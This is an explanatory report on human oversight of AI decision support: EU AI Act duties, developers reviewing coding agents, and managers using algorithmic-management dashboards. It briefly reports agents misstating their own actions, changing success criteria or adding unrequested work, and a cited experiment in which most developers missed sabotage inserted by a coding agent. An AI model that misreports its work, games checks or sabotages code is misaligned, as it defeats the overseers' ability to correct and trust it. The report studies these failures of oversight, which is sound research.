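# How professionals experience human oversight of AI decision support

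## What human oversight of AI decision support involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring, checking, steering or stopping an AI system to prevent or correct harm and error. A technician who stands beside a factory robot with a stop button does this work, and so does a credit officer who reads a computed score before refusing a loan. Much of this oversight now concerns AI decision support, meaning systems that recommend, rank, predict or draft while a person remains answerable for the result. The person who carries out the oversight is called the overseer, though the word rarely appears in job titles.

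Lawmakers have come to rely on human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's review of 41 policy documents, in which he found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. Critics, including Green, argue that people often supervise such systems poorly and that their presence can lend legitimacy to flawed software. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that organisations adopt many of these systems to improve on imperfect human experts, then appoint the same experts to supervise them.

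### Three working situations

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps with tools on its own before a person sees the result. For example, a software developer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a payment service. The agent searches the code, edits four files, runs the tests and hands over a finished change, and the developer has to decide whether it goes into the live product. A copilot is an assistant built into a work tool that suggests text, code or actions as the person works, so the developer sees each suggestion while writing. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles*, Unger, Valarini and colleagues (2026), researchers at the software company SAP, describe a growing literature in which the developer turns from a "writer of code" into a "controller and reviewer".

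The second case comes from the European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples for companies that have to classify their AI systems. A law firm's system combines each junior lawyer's billing hours, turnaround times, responsiveness to email and participation in voluntary activities into a score, which it uses to allocate client work. Suppose a partner sees these scores on a decision dashboard, a screen of scores, forecasts or alerts that someone is expected to act on. The partner is a people manager, someone who directs and evaluates employees. Using software to do part of that job, by instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, is called algorithmic management. A slow reply to an email lowers the score whether the lawyer was idle or in court all day, and the partner may have to ask which it was.

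In an emergency department, a doctor reads an AI risk score that places a waiting patient low in the queue. The doctor is a subject-matter expert, a professional who knows the field the AI advises on. If there is time, the doctor can also examine the patient, which is an advantage over the AI.

Most research on human oversight of AI decision support covers one profession at a time. The SAP study, for example, used 20 interviews and a workshop of 24 people, all focused on software development on one company's platform. Comparing developers, managers and doctors therefore requires combining studies with different questions and methods.

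### Approving, monitoring and reviewing in aggregate

A person can oversee an AI's output in different ways. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, documents a seminar in the summer of 2025 at which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished two of them. A "human in the loop" approves the output before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" can intervene while monitoring a system that runs by itself. A working group on hiring software at the same seminar also distinguished reviewing individual matches of applicants to jobs from monitoring how the algorithm performs overall. Reviewing results in aggregate catches things that in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight miss.

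Human oversight of AI decision support involves checking both individual decisions and overall patterns, because each check can miss problems that the other reveals. In a company with 200 full-time and 100 part-time employees, for example, a performance system might place 20 people from each group in the lowest band. A manager who approves the scores one by one may find a plausible reason for all 40, and only someone who compares the groups will notice that part-timers are placed there twice as often, at 20 percent against 10. Conversely, a system that is right about 98 percent of employees has good aggregate figures, but these don't help the woman whose sick leave it recorded as unexplained absence. The seminar's working group also distinguished individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination, and the remedies differ accordingly, from alerting a decision-maker or redoing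 a task to retraining the system.

The tool does not determine the mode of oversight. A developer who accepts or rejects each copilot suggestion is approving every output. A developer using an agent may monitor it, watching the steps and interrupting, or may wait and approve the finished change. In the second case, a person decides on the final output but not on the commands the agent ran along the way. A team leader who compares the monthly defect rates of agent-written and human-written code is reviewing in aggregate, without having approved anything.

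Organisations can also choose whether people check every output or only samples, and whether they check routinely or only when an affected person asks. In some designs, the system's uncertainty determines whether a person is involved. In one that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a preset probability. If the set contains several answers, a person chooses among them; if it contains only one, the decision goes through automatically. For certain tasks, restricting people's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate. However, a single answer can still be wrong. With the probability set at 95 percent, up to one set in twenty may lack the correct answer, and nobody checks those that contain only one answer.

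### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can hold any of these positions and still achieve nothing. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, hold that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they ask what a person needs to do this. The person must have some action available that would avert the harm, know of both the danger and the remedy, be capable of acting, and want to act. From these requirements they derive four conditions, and they call an overseer effective if and only if all four hold.

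**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. The overseer of an assembly-line robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone with what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. A manager who can mark a score as disputed has only a pseudo-option if the bonus calculation still uses the original number.

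**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the decision situation. The overseer has to understand roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. A doctor using a risk score should know, for example, that the system had no access to this morning's blood test, but doesn't need to be able to reproduce the calculation.

**Self-control** here means the basic ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can the job itself. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails no matter how good the controls are.

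**Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role. An overseer can lack them because of ill will, as when a racist overseer overturns high rankings for applicants of colour, but also because of an ordinary conflict between two duties. In the paper's example, a personnel manager must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software's selection. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people whose applications look weaker.

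The first three conditions together amount, on this account, to moral responsibility. That has an awkward consequence for decision support, where by definition a person remains answerable for the result. A manager who can neither change a score nor find out what went into it is answerable on the organisation chart and, in the moral sense, not responsible. (The authors warn against carrying their notion straight over into law, where definitions of responsibility vary.)

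The scheme is a conceptual argument, and its authors acknowledge that some of its links to working conditions still need considerable empirical research. It also relies heavily on the vague word "sufficient". The authors reasonably argue that different settings call for different amounts of power and knowledge, but this leaves an organisation to find its own threshold. The borders between the conditions are not sharp either. When Langer and Sterz presented the joint work at the 2025 seminar, they included self-control in causal power and counted three conditions. The scheme is still more useful than a general call for a human in the loop, because it lists ways oversight can fail.

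It also distinguishes between control and traceability, which overseers and their employers tend to demand together. Control is the practical power to limit, steer, override or stop the AI. Designers provide it through stop buttons, manual takeover and ways to undo or override a decision. An override is any human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the AI did, on what basis, and who decided what. Log files and explanations of outputs support it. Overseers can have one without the other. A developer may have a complete record of an agent's actions but no way to reverse them. A doctor may be allowed to overrule any score but have to guess when to do so, because they don't know what the score is based on.

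A log opened a week later can't help the patient who has already gone home, though it can improve the next decision and is almost indispensable for aggregate review. A reporting rule can also improve the record while weakening control over individual decisions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override, and who doubt they could explain themselves well, may leave a wrong output alone.

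### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The organisation that develops a system (the provider) must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) must appoint those people. The Act's two main articles on oversight place no duty on the overseer personally.

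The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
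- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

Sterz and colleagues link understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and link the powers to override and halt the system to causal power and self-control. They find the list uneven. It includes a requirement as concrete as a stop button but leaves "properly understand" vague. It includes automation bias but not other well-known biases, and it omits the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand as much as the output. Almost nothing in the text corresponds to fitting intentions, so the personnel manager with two conflicting duties could satisfy every item.

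Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities have some leeway on this requirement.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, keep its logs, and suspend its use and notify the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Lauber-Rönsberg writes that the overseer may be an employee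 who uses the system at work or an outsider.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The date for the Annex III uses was previously 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

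The law firm's partner belongs to the December 2027 group. Annex III, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A system remains covered even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission counts a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to a wrong route is not covered, because any monitoring of staff is incidental.

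It is less clear which date applies to the doctor's tool. A risk score that qualifies as a medical device would normally fall under the August 2028 date, and the amending law allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for such products where medical device rules already give equivalent protection. However, emergency triage is also an Annex III use. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads draft Commission guidelines as requiring a triage tool that is also a medical device to satisfy both sets of rules. If so, the earlier date would presumably apply.

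Annex III does not list software development, so Articles 14 and 26 will usually not apply to the developer's coding agent unless the company also uses it to evaluate the developers. A lighter duty already applies to every organisation that deploys AI, including the developer's employer. Each must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. Since July 2026, the law has stated expressly that employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

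## How software developers supervise coding assistants and agents

The AI Act leaves most supervision of coding agents to developers and their employers, so interviews with developers can show what it involves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Twelve used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers, all at Microsoft, asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of work: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring the run and reviewing the result.

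The sample is narrow because 12 of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company; confidentiality agreements and competition made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, which is old for research on coding agents, and the participants mostly delegated small tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their before-during-after questions helped produce the fourfold division. The study is therefore better evidence that these kinds of oversight exist than of how common each is, especially since it mostly describes frequency in words rather than counts.

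### Limits and plans

Developers set limits before they delegate anything to an agent. They keep an instruction file next to the code that explains the project and its rules, bar the agent from certain code libraries, and choose how much it may do without asking. One participant maintained a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. All 17 participants acknowledged the need to constrain agents, but while some spent a lot of time on configuration, one used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings.

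Several participants doubted that these limits gave them much control. Most steered agents through the prompt for each task, although experienced colleagues argued that the quality of the output depends largely on standing instructions. One developer could not have changed the setup because another team had installed the agent and probably chosen its model. Others did not know what happened to customer data that the agent sent to outside companies. Even before the agent started writing code, these developers had too little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access.

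The developer and the agent then draft a plan together. The developer picks among possible approaches and questions odd choices, such as why the design needs two components where one might do. If the agent still misunderstands what they want, some developers write the core of the solution themselves and let it fill in the rest. They also split large tasks into pieces that they can test separately. One participant had not done this, and the agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, lost track of it, and hours later decided differently in another part. Dhanorkar and colleagues give no count for joint planning, but they cite 14 of the 17 participants in describing it.

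Participants couldn't always tell in advance how much detail to put in a plan. The agent guesses when there is too little, but a developer who writes too much might as well have written the code. One participant gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may build this with a fixed stop at T, whereas an experienced programmer would have added a setting for how long the stop lasts. One participant compared a good prompt to a coherent story that the writer has 15 seconds to compose.

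More recent work suggests that planning has become more important. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads posted between May and August 2026. For many of these developers, the plan also served as the agent's instructions, so they put their effort into writing it. One wrote a "change contract" before each task, which listed the files the agent could touch, the behaviour to expect and what it must leave alone. Another said that with a good plan, agents could run for days without interruption, much longer than the small tasks described in the 2025 interviews would take.

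### Monitoring and review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely monitored agents during a run. Most didn't deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who looked at it only skimmed. The researchers suspect that small tasks explain this, because when an agent finishes in a few minutes, there is little to watch and the developer can check the result instead.

Developers who watch an agent work can still miss its mistakes, because the reasoning it displays may not match what it does. One participant estimated that an agent's account of its own actions was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. When they spotted a problem, they often couldn't correct it midway. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get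 it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Park and colleagues found enough inattention to make it a separate stage of supervision. They distinguish "Monitor" from "Wait", in which the developer leaves the agent running and does something else. Some developers planned the next task while they waited, and one watched YouTube. In the first 30 Reddit threads they analysed, the researchers marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. These figures measure what people wrote about rather than how they spent their time, and people may simply complain more about review, but the figures are consistent with the interviews.

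Dhanorkar's participants discussed review more than any other form of oversight. They went file by file through the "diff", which highlights the changes between the old and new code. They ran tests, tried out the feature by hand, or asked another AI model to judge the code. How thoroughly they did this depended on the stakes. A developer whose code formed part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

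Reading someone else's code is slow, and agents produce a lot of code. One participant who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the agent's code handled it. Corrections add more reading, because an agent may alter other parts of the program while fixing a fault, and the developer then feels obliged to read everything again. If a 600-line change needs three rounds of correction, the developer may have to read 2,400 lines in total.

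### Four shortcuts in review

Developers respond to this volume by reviewing less. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four assumptions that let their participants do so. The researchers at first disagreed about whether these assumptions were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, but eventually agreed that they were imperfect but necessary. That seems fair, though each assumption can be wrong.

A developer who helped write a plan may check only the plan and the end result, and ignore the steps between. "I don't care what it does in between," one participant said. This works only if the plan is complete and the agent follows it. Developers in the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied described agents that changed the success criteria along the way or added work nobody had requested. One developer whom the researchers observed also pointed out that no plan captures everything its author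 wants, and that the agent fills the gaps by guessing. Rereading the plan won't reveal those guesses, because they appear only in the code.

**Developers use passing tests as a proxy for correctness.** Test results are much quicker to read than code. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code at all. Several participants recognised that this shortcut is only as good as the tests. Tests check only what someone thought to test. Suppose an agent adds refunds to a payment service but also writes code that copies customers' card numbers into a log file. A test that checks whether the money arrives will still pass. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

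Before submitting code, one developer skimmed it instead of reading it in full, glancing at the name and inputs of each function and asking the agent about any that looked unnecessary. The developer also compared the agent's explanations with its changes and was satisfied if they matched. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function, but it will probably miss a wrong calculation inside a function with a sensible name. Reading only the agent's summary is an even weaker check, because the developer cannot notice a change that the summary leaves out.

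**Some developers rely on trust where they lack knowledge.** One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in cases like this, and reviewing every line gives less assurance when the reviewer cannot yet recognise bad Go. Another participant gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. How much safety this adds depends on whether the agents fail independently. If each is wrong on one task in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one in a hundred. If they learned from similar material and fail on the same tasks, both could be wrong on nearly one in ten, and their agreement would be very little evidence that the code is correct.

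### Why review became the bottleneck

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, examined why teams struggle to keep up with reviewing AI-generated code. They interviewed five practitioners and drew on a late-2025 survey of 50 computer science alumni. They argue that AI has made code quick and easy to produce, while review still depends on a person who understands the surrounding system and reads no faster than before.

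One interviewee, a software architect, estimated that reviewing an AI's one-shot implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as the AI takes to generate it. At that rate, a developer who did nothing but review could check only a quarter to a third of what a single agent can produce. The estimate compares review time with generation time, so it doesn't show whether review, or the whole job, takes longer than it did before AI.

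Review is also hard because bad AI-generated code can look sound. Stolze and Strässle use the term "false correctness" for code that runs and seems reasonable but does not fit the system's design, or that nobody can explain. One interviewee described it as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for months without enough review, until the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. These accounts do not establish that AI-assisted code is generally harder to maintain. Stolze and Strässle also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in maintainability between AI-assisted and unassisted code.

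The interviewees responded by spreading supervision over three layers, which Stolze and Strässle call layered supervision. The first layer consists of preventive rules in specifications, architectural plans and "steering files" that instruct the AI before it generates anything. The architect spent two thirds of the working time refining specifications. Steering files were not yet common in late 2025, when 13 of the 50 survey respondents reported using them. Preventive rules can fail if the AI ignores them or the file is out of date.

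The second layer is automated checks, including tests and "linting", in which a program scans code for violations of set rules. For example, a team might have a rule that the code for a web page must never read the customer database directly. If the rule is in a steering file, the assistant may not follow it, but a linting rule blocks any change that breaks it, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. One interviewee thought any rule that matters should be enforced by linting, so that reviewers don't have to keep making the same comment. Some of the Reddit developers in Park's study reached the same conclusion and set up "hooks", small scripts that run automatically at fixed points, for example to test the code after every edit.

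Human judgement is the third layer, and it covers what nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a design will still make sense in two years. The interviewees did not always expect people to understand every line. One asked instead for "operational explainability", meaning that someone must be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct how it works when necessary. A short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its individual lines, while a database migration requires precise knowledge of each statement.

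The architect also watched the AI step by step and interrupted early, while Dhanorkar's participants mostly skipped such close monitoring. The findings may differ because the tasks or the people were different. The architect's team also used three planning agents to propose approaches and a fourth agent to rank them, partly to detect when one had drifted from the intended plan.

Other developers hand parts of the review to agents. In the Reddit threads, some had models from different companies check one another's work, and others had agents check separately for security problems, missing tests and needless complexity. One developer said that agents had removed the obvious mistakes before a change reached human review. This saves effort, but the reviewing agent may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, so agreement between them can mislead. Park and colleagues did not measure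 whether delegated review improves the code.

Stolze and Strässle did not measure whether layered supervision works. Their account rests on reports from five people, one of whom became a co-author after Stolze had settled the analysis. The architect warned that the team's methods suited a modern, consistent codebase and would probably not transfer to old systems that had grown over many years. Programmers used linting and automated tests long before AI, but more now depends on them. In the survey, 23 of the 50 respondents wanted support with standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and eight said that responsibility for such code had become more diffuse.

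### How much autonomy developers allow

Larger surveys show that most developers still want to approve what an agent does. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports the site's late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Of these, 59 percent used agents at work, compared with 31 percent in the site's 2025 survey. Yet 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked them from making system changes without approval.

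Mistrust of agents has eased but is still widespread. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026, and for security it fell from 56 to 44 percent. Including milder concern, the 2026 totals were 82 percent for accuracy and 77 percent for security and data privacy (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

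Comparisons between the 2025 and 2026 figures need some caution. The 2025 survey, announced in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), had more than 49,000 responses, while the 2026 survey had 1,100. People also choose whether to take part in the annual survey, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see it (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). A change of ten points could partly reflect who answered, but the growth in agent use is probably too large to explain that way.

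*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examined how much autonomy developers would give AI, and why. The study placed answers from 448 Microsoft developers on a five-level scale, from no AI to AI that decides and acts by itself. Two steps on the scale matter most. At the first, the AI goes from making suggestions to producing work that the developer must approve. At the second, approval becomes optional, but the developer keeps a veto. Most respondents accepted AI producing work under their oversight, though answers varied considerably between tasks and people. They were least willing to grant autonomy in design, in work with other people and in work they saw as part of who they are.

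Developers had different reasons for letting AI make decisions and for letting it act on their behalf. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act. Those who identified with a task were less likely to let it make the decisions, while those who found a task demanding were more likely to. The last result is a little concerning, since the AI's decisions may also be hard to check on demanding tasks.

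These are stated preferences from one company, and the researchers asked about the next one to three years. They invited 8,000 people, received 1,193 responses and excluded 412 participants whose written answers had too little content to classify, so developers without a strong opinion are likely to be missing.

### Supervising several agents at once

In Stack Overflow's April survey, 68 percent preferred a single agent to a setup with several. Developers who run several in parallel face problems with attention as well as review. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 such developers at Microsoft's research organisation in June 2026, half of them doctoral interns. On average, these early adopters estimated doing 45 percent of their coding with parallel sessions, 49 percent with a single AI session and only 6 percent without AI. They most commonly ran three sessions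 at a time.

All 14 developers described problems with running several agents at once. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and they returned to sessions that had been waiting for an answer. Two agents could also change the same file in incompatible ways. One developer who had let tasks overlap spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence. To cope, the developers divided the work so that agents would not overlap, kept written logs, and arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance.

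Long and colleagues built these habits into a tool. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or touch the same file, a logger summarises each session, and a dashboard shows whether each agent is running, has finished or needs attention. In August 2026 they tested it with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work. Each developer had 20 minutes for six coding tasks with the tool and another 20 minutes for six comparable tasks without it. The researchers varied which condition came first and which project was used in each.

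With the tool, participants finished an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2 and completed 63 percent more tasks per minute. At their busiest, they ran an average of 3.3 agents at once instead of 2.3. Their average rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed their attention rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale.

Participants' sense of control rose only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.3, and their rating of how well their interventions redirected an agent rose from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither change was statistically significant, though with only 16 participants the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The interviews afterwards suggest why there may have been no improvement. A dashboard can show that an agent is busy without showing whether it is doing the right thing, and some participants said that the tedious work of keeping track had helped them remember what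 each agent was doing. One admitted to "not thinking as hard" with the tool. Another felt less inclined to inspect the work closely once the plan was on the screen and progressing. Nine of the 16 said neither setup made output easier to verify than the other.

The 63 percent figure also leaves out the stage that Stolze and Strässle's interviewees found to be the bottleneck, because participants did not have to review the code or merge it into a shared project. Long and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they had barely reviewed the code. If developers do review properly, and the architect's estimate that review takes three to four times as long as generation is close to right, a tool that helps them run one more agent will mainly lengthen the queue of code waiting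 for review.

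## How people managers use and question AI dashboards

A people manager who doubts a score about an employee often has to ask the employee what happened. The manager can't rerun the week that produced the score, whereas a developer who doubts an agent's work can read the code or run it again. The manager also has power over the employee, and the score they are supposed to check may affect who gets the weekend shifts, a bonus or a warning.

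The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, groups 15 uses of algorithmic management tools into three classes.

| Class | Uses |
|---|---|
| Instructing | Allocating work schedules; allocating activities; assigning clients to workers; giving task instructions |
| Monitoring | Tracking completion of work, working time, speed, location, fatigue or alertness, health and safety, and the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails |
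| Evaluating | Setting targets; rewarding good performance; sanctioning poor performance; keeping a performance leaderboard |

Many of these tools are not AI. The OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so a digital time clock would count, and a leaderboard can be just a sorted list. The EU's AI Act therefore covers only some of these tools. Suppliers can also use the AI label for marketing. Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, interviewed a supplier that had sold shift-planning software for nearly two decades before adding machine learning to forecast staffing needs. Its head of technical development acknowledged that the term "AI" helped to attract customers.

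### From a scan to a warning

In Amazon's warehouses, measurements of employees' work lead to decisions about them. Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied these workers for two years for *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, following their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. After workers scan a badge to start a shift, a scanner records each item and shelf and the time between scans. Software turns these records into a "rate", or tasks completed per hour. In online discussions, workers described more than 200 items an hour as standard for newly hired pickers, who fetch goods from the shelves, and 420 as the expectation in peak season.

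If a worker stops scanning for more than about three to five minutes, the system records "time off task". The manager, who can follow each worker's progress on a laptop, then asks for an explanation. The manager can accept it and clear the record, or give a verbal warning and escalate from there. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task would mean instant dismissal.

So a manager checks the data before a worker is penalized. But the manager may not have seen what happened in the missing 20 minutes either, and has to decide whether to believe the worker. The system wrongly recorded one worker as on a break for an hour. Her manager believed her, which she put down to their decent relationship, and she thought others might have had trouble.

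The rate can also mislead when the record is accurate. Workers described scanners that logged them out in the middle of a task and conveyor breakdowns that counted as their own misses. One said breaks counted against the rate. If the target is 200 items an hour, a picker who takes one 15-minute break in five hours must pick about 211 an hour the rest of the time to meet it. These accounts come from workers rather than managers, and 16 interviews can't show how often the system errs or how often managers correct it.

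### What the screen leaves out

Supervisors at Amazon's French warehouses could see each worker's latest error, the time of every scan, the number of items scanned in the last hour and any interruptions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. One indicator marked an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Two others flagged interruptions, one for those lasting one to ten minutes and the other for those of ten minutes or more. France's data protection authority found that all three led to excessive monitoring, and fined the company €32 million for these and other breaches. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, summarises the decision in *Employee monitoring*.

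Thresholds like these influence what a supervisor notices. A pause of 50 seconds raises no flag but a pause of 70 seconds does, and the flag doesn't show why the worker paused. Work without scanning is even harder to see. Packers scan all day, but someone who restocks their stations or trains new colleagues hardly scans at all, so a manager who relied on the screen alone might conclude that a trainer was the least productive person on the floor. One worker Cheon and Erickson interviewed had to enter a code by hand so that time spent teaching wouldn't look like idleness.

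A dashboard's labels can also mislead managers. In People Managing People's *Continuous Performance Feedback Sounds Transformative*, the consultant Andrew Whyatt-Sames recalls a line manager who agreed when a system called an employee a "strong communicator". The model was using attendance at meetings as a stand-in for communication, and nobody had told the managers. This is a single anecdote from someone who advises companies on AI, but other managers could easily make the same mistake.

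Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, makes it easier to give each manager a different dashboard. For *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who build, study or advise on dashboards. Almost all expected dashboards to survive for monitoring and recurring questions. They also worried that people would rely on AI output they didn't understand, and that personalised views would weaken shared understanding. Suppose a store manager's dashboard ranks staff by sales and the regional manager's ranks them by customer complaints. The two could disagree about an employee without realising that they are looking at different measures.

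### What managers say about their tools

The broadest evidence on managers' own views is the survey behind the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). More than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States reported which tools their firms provided.

| Share of managers whose firms use the tools | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
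|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

US firms also use more of the tools at once. According to the OECD's *AI and work* page, 76 percent of US managers said their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often provided three to five. The gap is especially wide for monitoring conversations and messages. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, puts the share of firms that do this at 55 percent in the US, 6 percent in Europe and 8 percent in Japan. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to use software to reward good performance (23 percent) than to sanction poor performance (14 percent).

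According to the OECD, 60 percent of managers said that the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, because they had more information, could decide faster and had more autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern, so at least about a quarter must have reported both better decisions and a concern. The most common concern, at 28 percent, was unclear accountability when a decision goes wrong. Twenty-seven percent said they could not follow the tools' logic, and the same share said that workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected.

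All of these figures measure managers' perceptions. The survey did not compare decisions made with and without the tools, and a manager who decides faster and with more data may feel better informed without being right more often. Managers' views on bias show how uncertain these perceptions are. US managers commonly believed the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Both groups could be right, since the tools differ, but few managers see enough scores to detect a bias that appears only in aggregate.

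Managers reported the gain in autonomy, and the people they manage may experience the opposite. FEPS, a progressive European policy foundation, describes a Norwegian survey in which workers associated algorithmic management with less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and lower trust. Workplace conditions seemed to matter a great deal, so these effects are not inevitable. Norway was not among the six countries in the OECD survey, and neither survey followed managers and workers in the same firm, so they don't establish that managers gain autonomy at workers' expense. A survey of managers would also be a poor way to find out. Although 63 percent of firms in the OECD survey reportedly consulted workers about the tools, TUAC notes that most of this consultation involved managers.

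### Discretion at four points in a decision

The OECD's finding on autonomy does not show at which stage of a decision managers have it. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis divide a decision into four phases: framing, evaluating, committing and enacting. They invited 1,256 top managers at large Italian organisations to answer ten open questions by email, and analysed 122 sets of written answers, which they call interviews. They then discussed their results with five academics and five senior managers.

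Managers frame a decision by defining the problem and choosing what data the system receives. One respondent's organisation withheld certain areas of knowledge from its AI. The danger at this point is that the software determines what is relevant before anyone has thought about it. The law firm's partner, for example, may want to know who is ready for a difficult client, but whoever set up the system has already decided that replying quickly to emails matters.

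In the evaluating phase, managers compare the AI's suggestions with earlier outcomes and expert judgement. Some organisations kept "why-not logs" of the reasons for resisting a suggestion. Rankings and scores draw attention to what is easy to count, so managers themselves have to account for what is hard to count.

Committing means making the choice and answering for it. One respondent thought autonomy was less about rejecting the AI's output than about "understanding why you agree". Another sometimes ignored suggestions that were not wrong but did not suit the organisation. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis argue that managers need permission to choose an option that looks worse on the numbers if they can justify its purpose. Without that permission, they may have only "symbolic autonomy", which exists in principle but which they can hardly use. A partner is close to that position if they have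 to defend every departure from the ranking to a committee but never have to defend following it.

When the decision takes effect, the AI may carry out routine steps within limits that people set and audit. Managers can use what they learn at this stage to change the data for the next decision. If they override a recommendation because it seems unfair, they can record the reason, add the case to the system's training examples and write a rule to prevent a repeat. After several notes about slow replies during trials, for example, the law firm might stop counting emails on court days.

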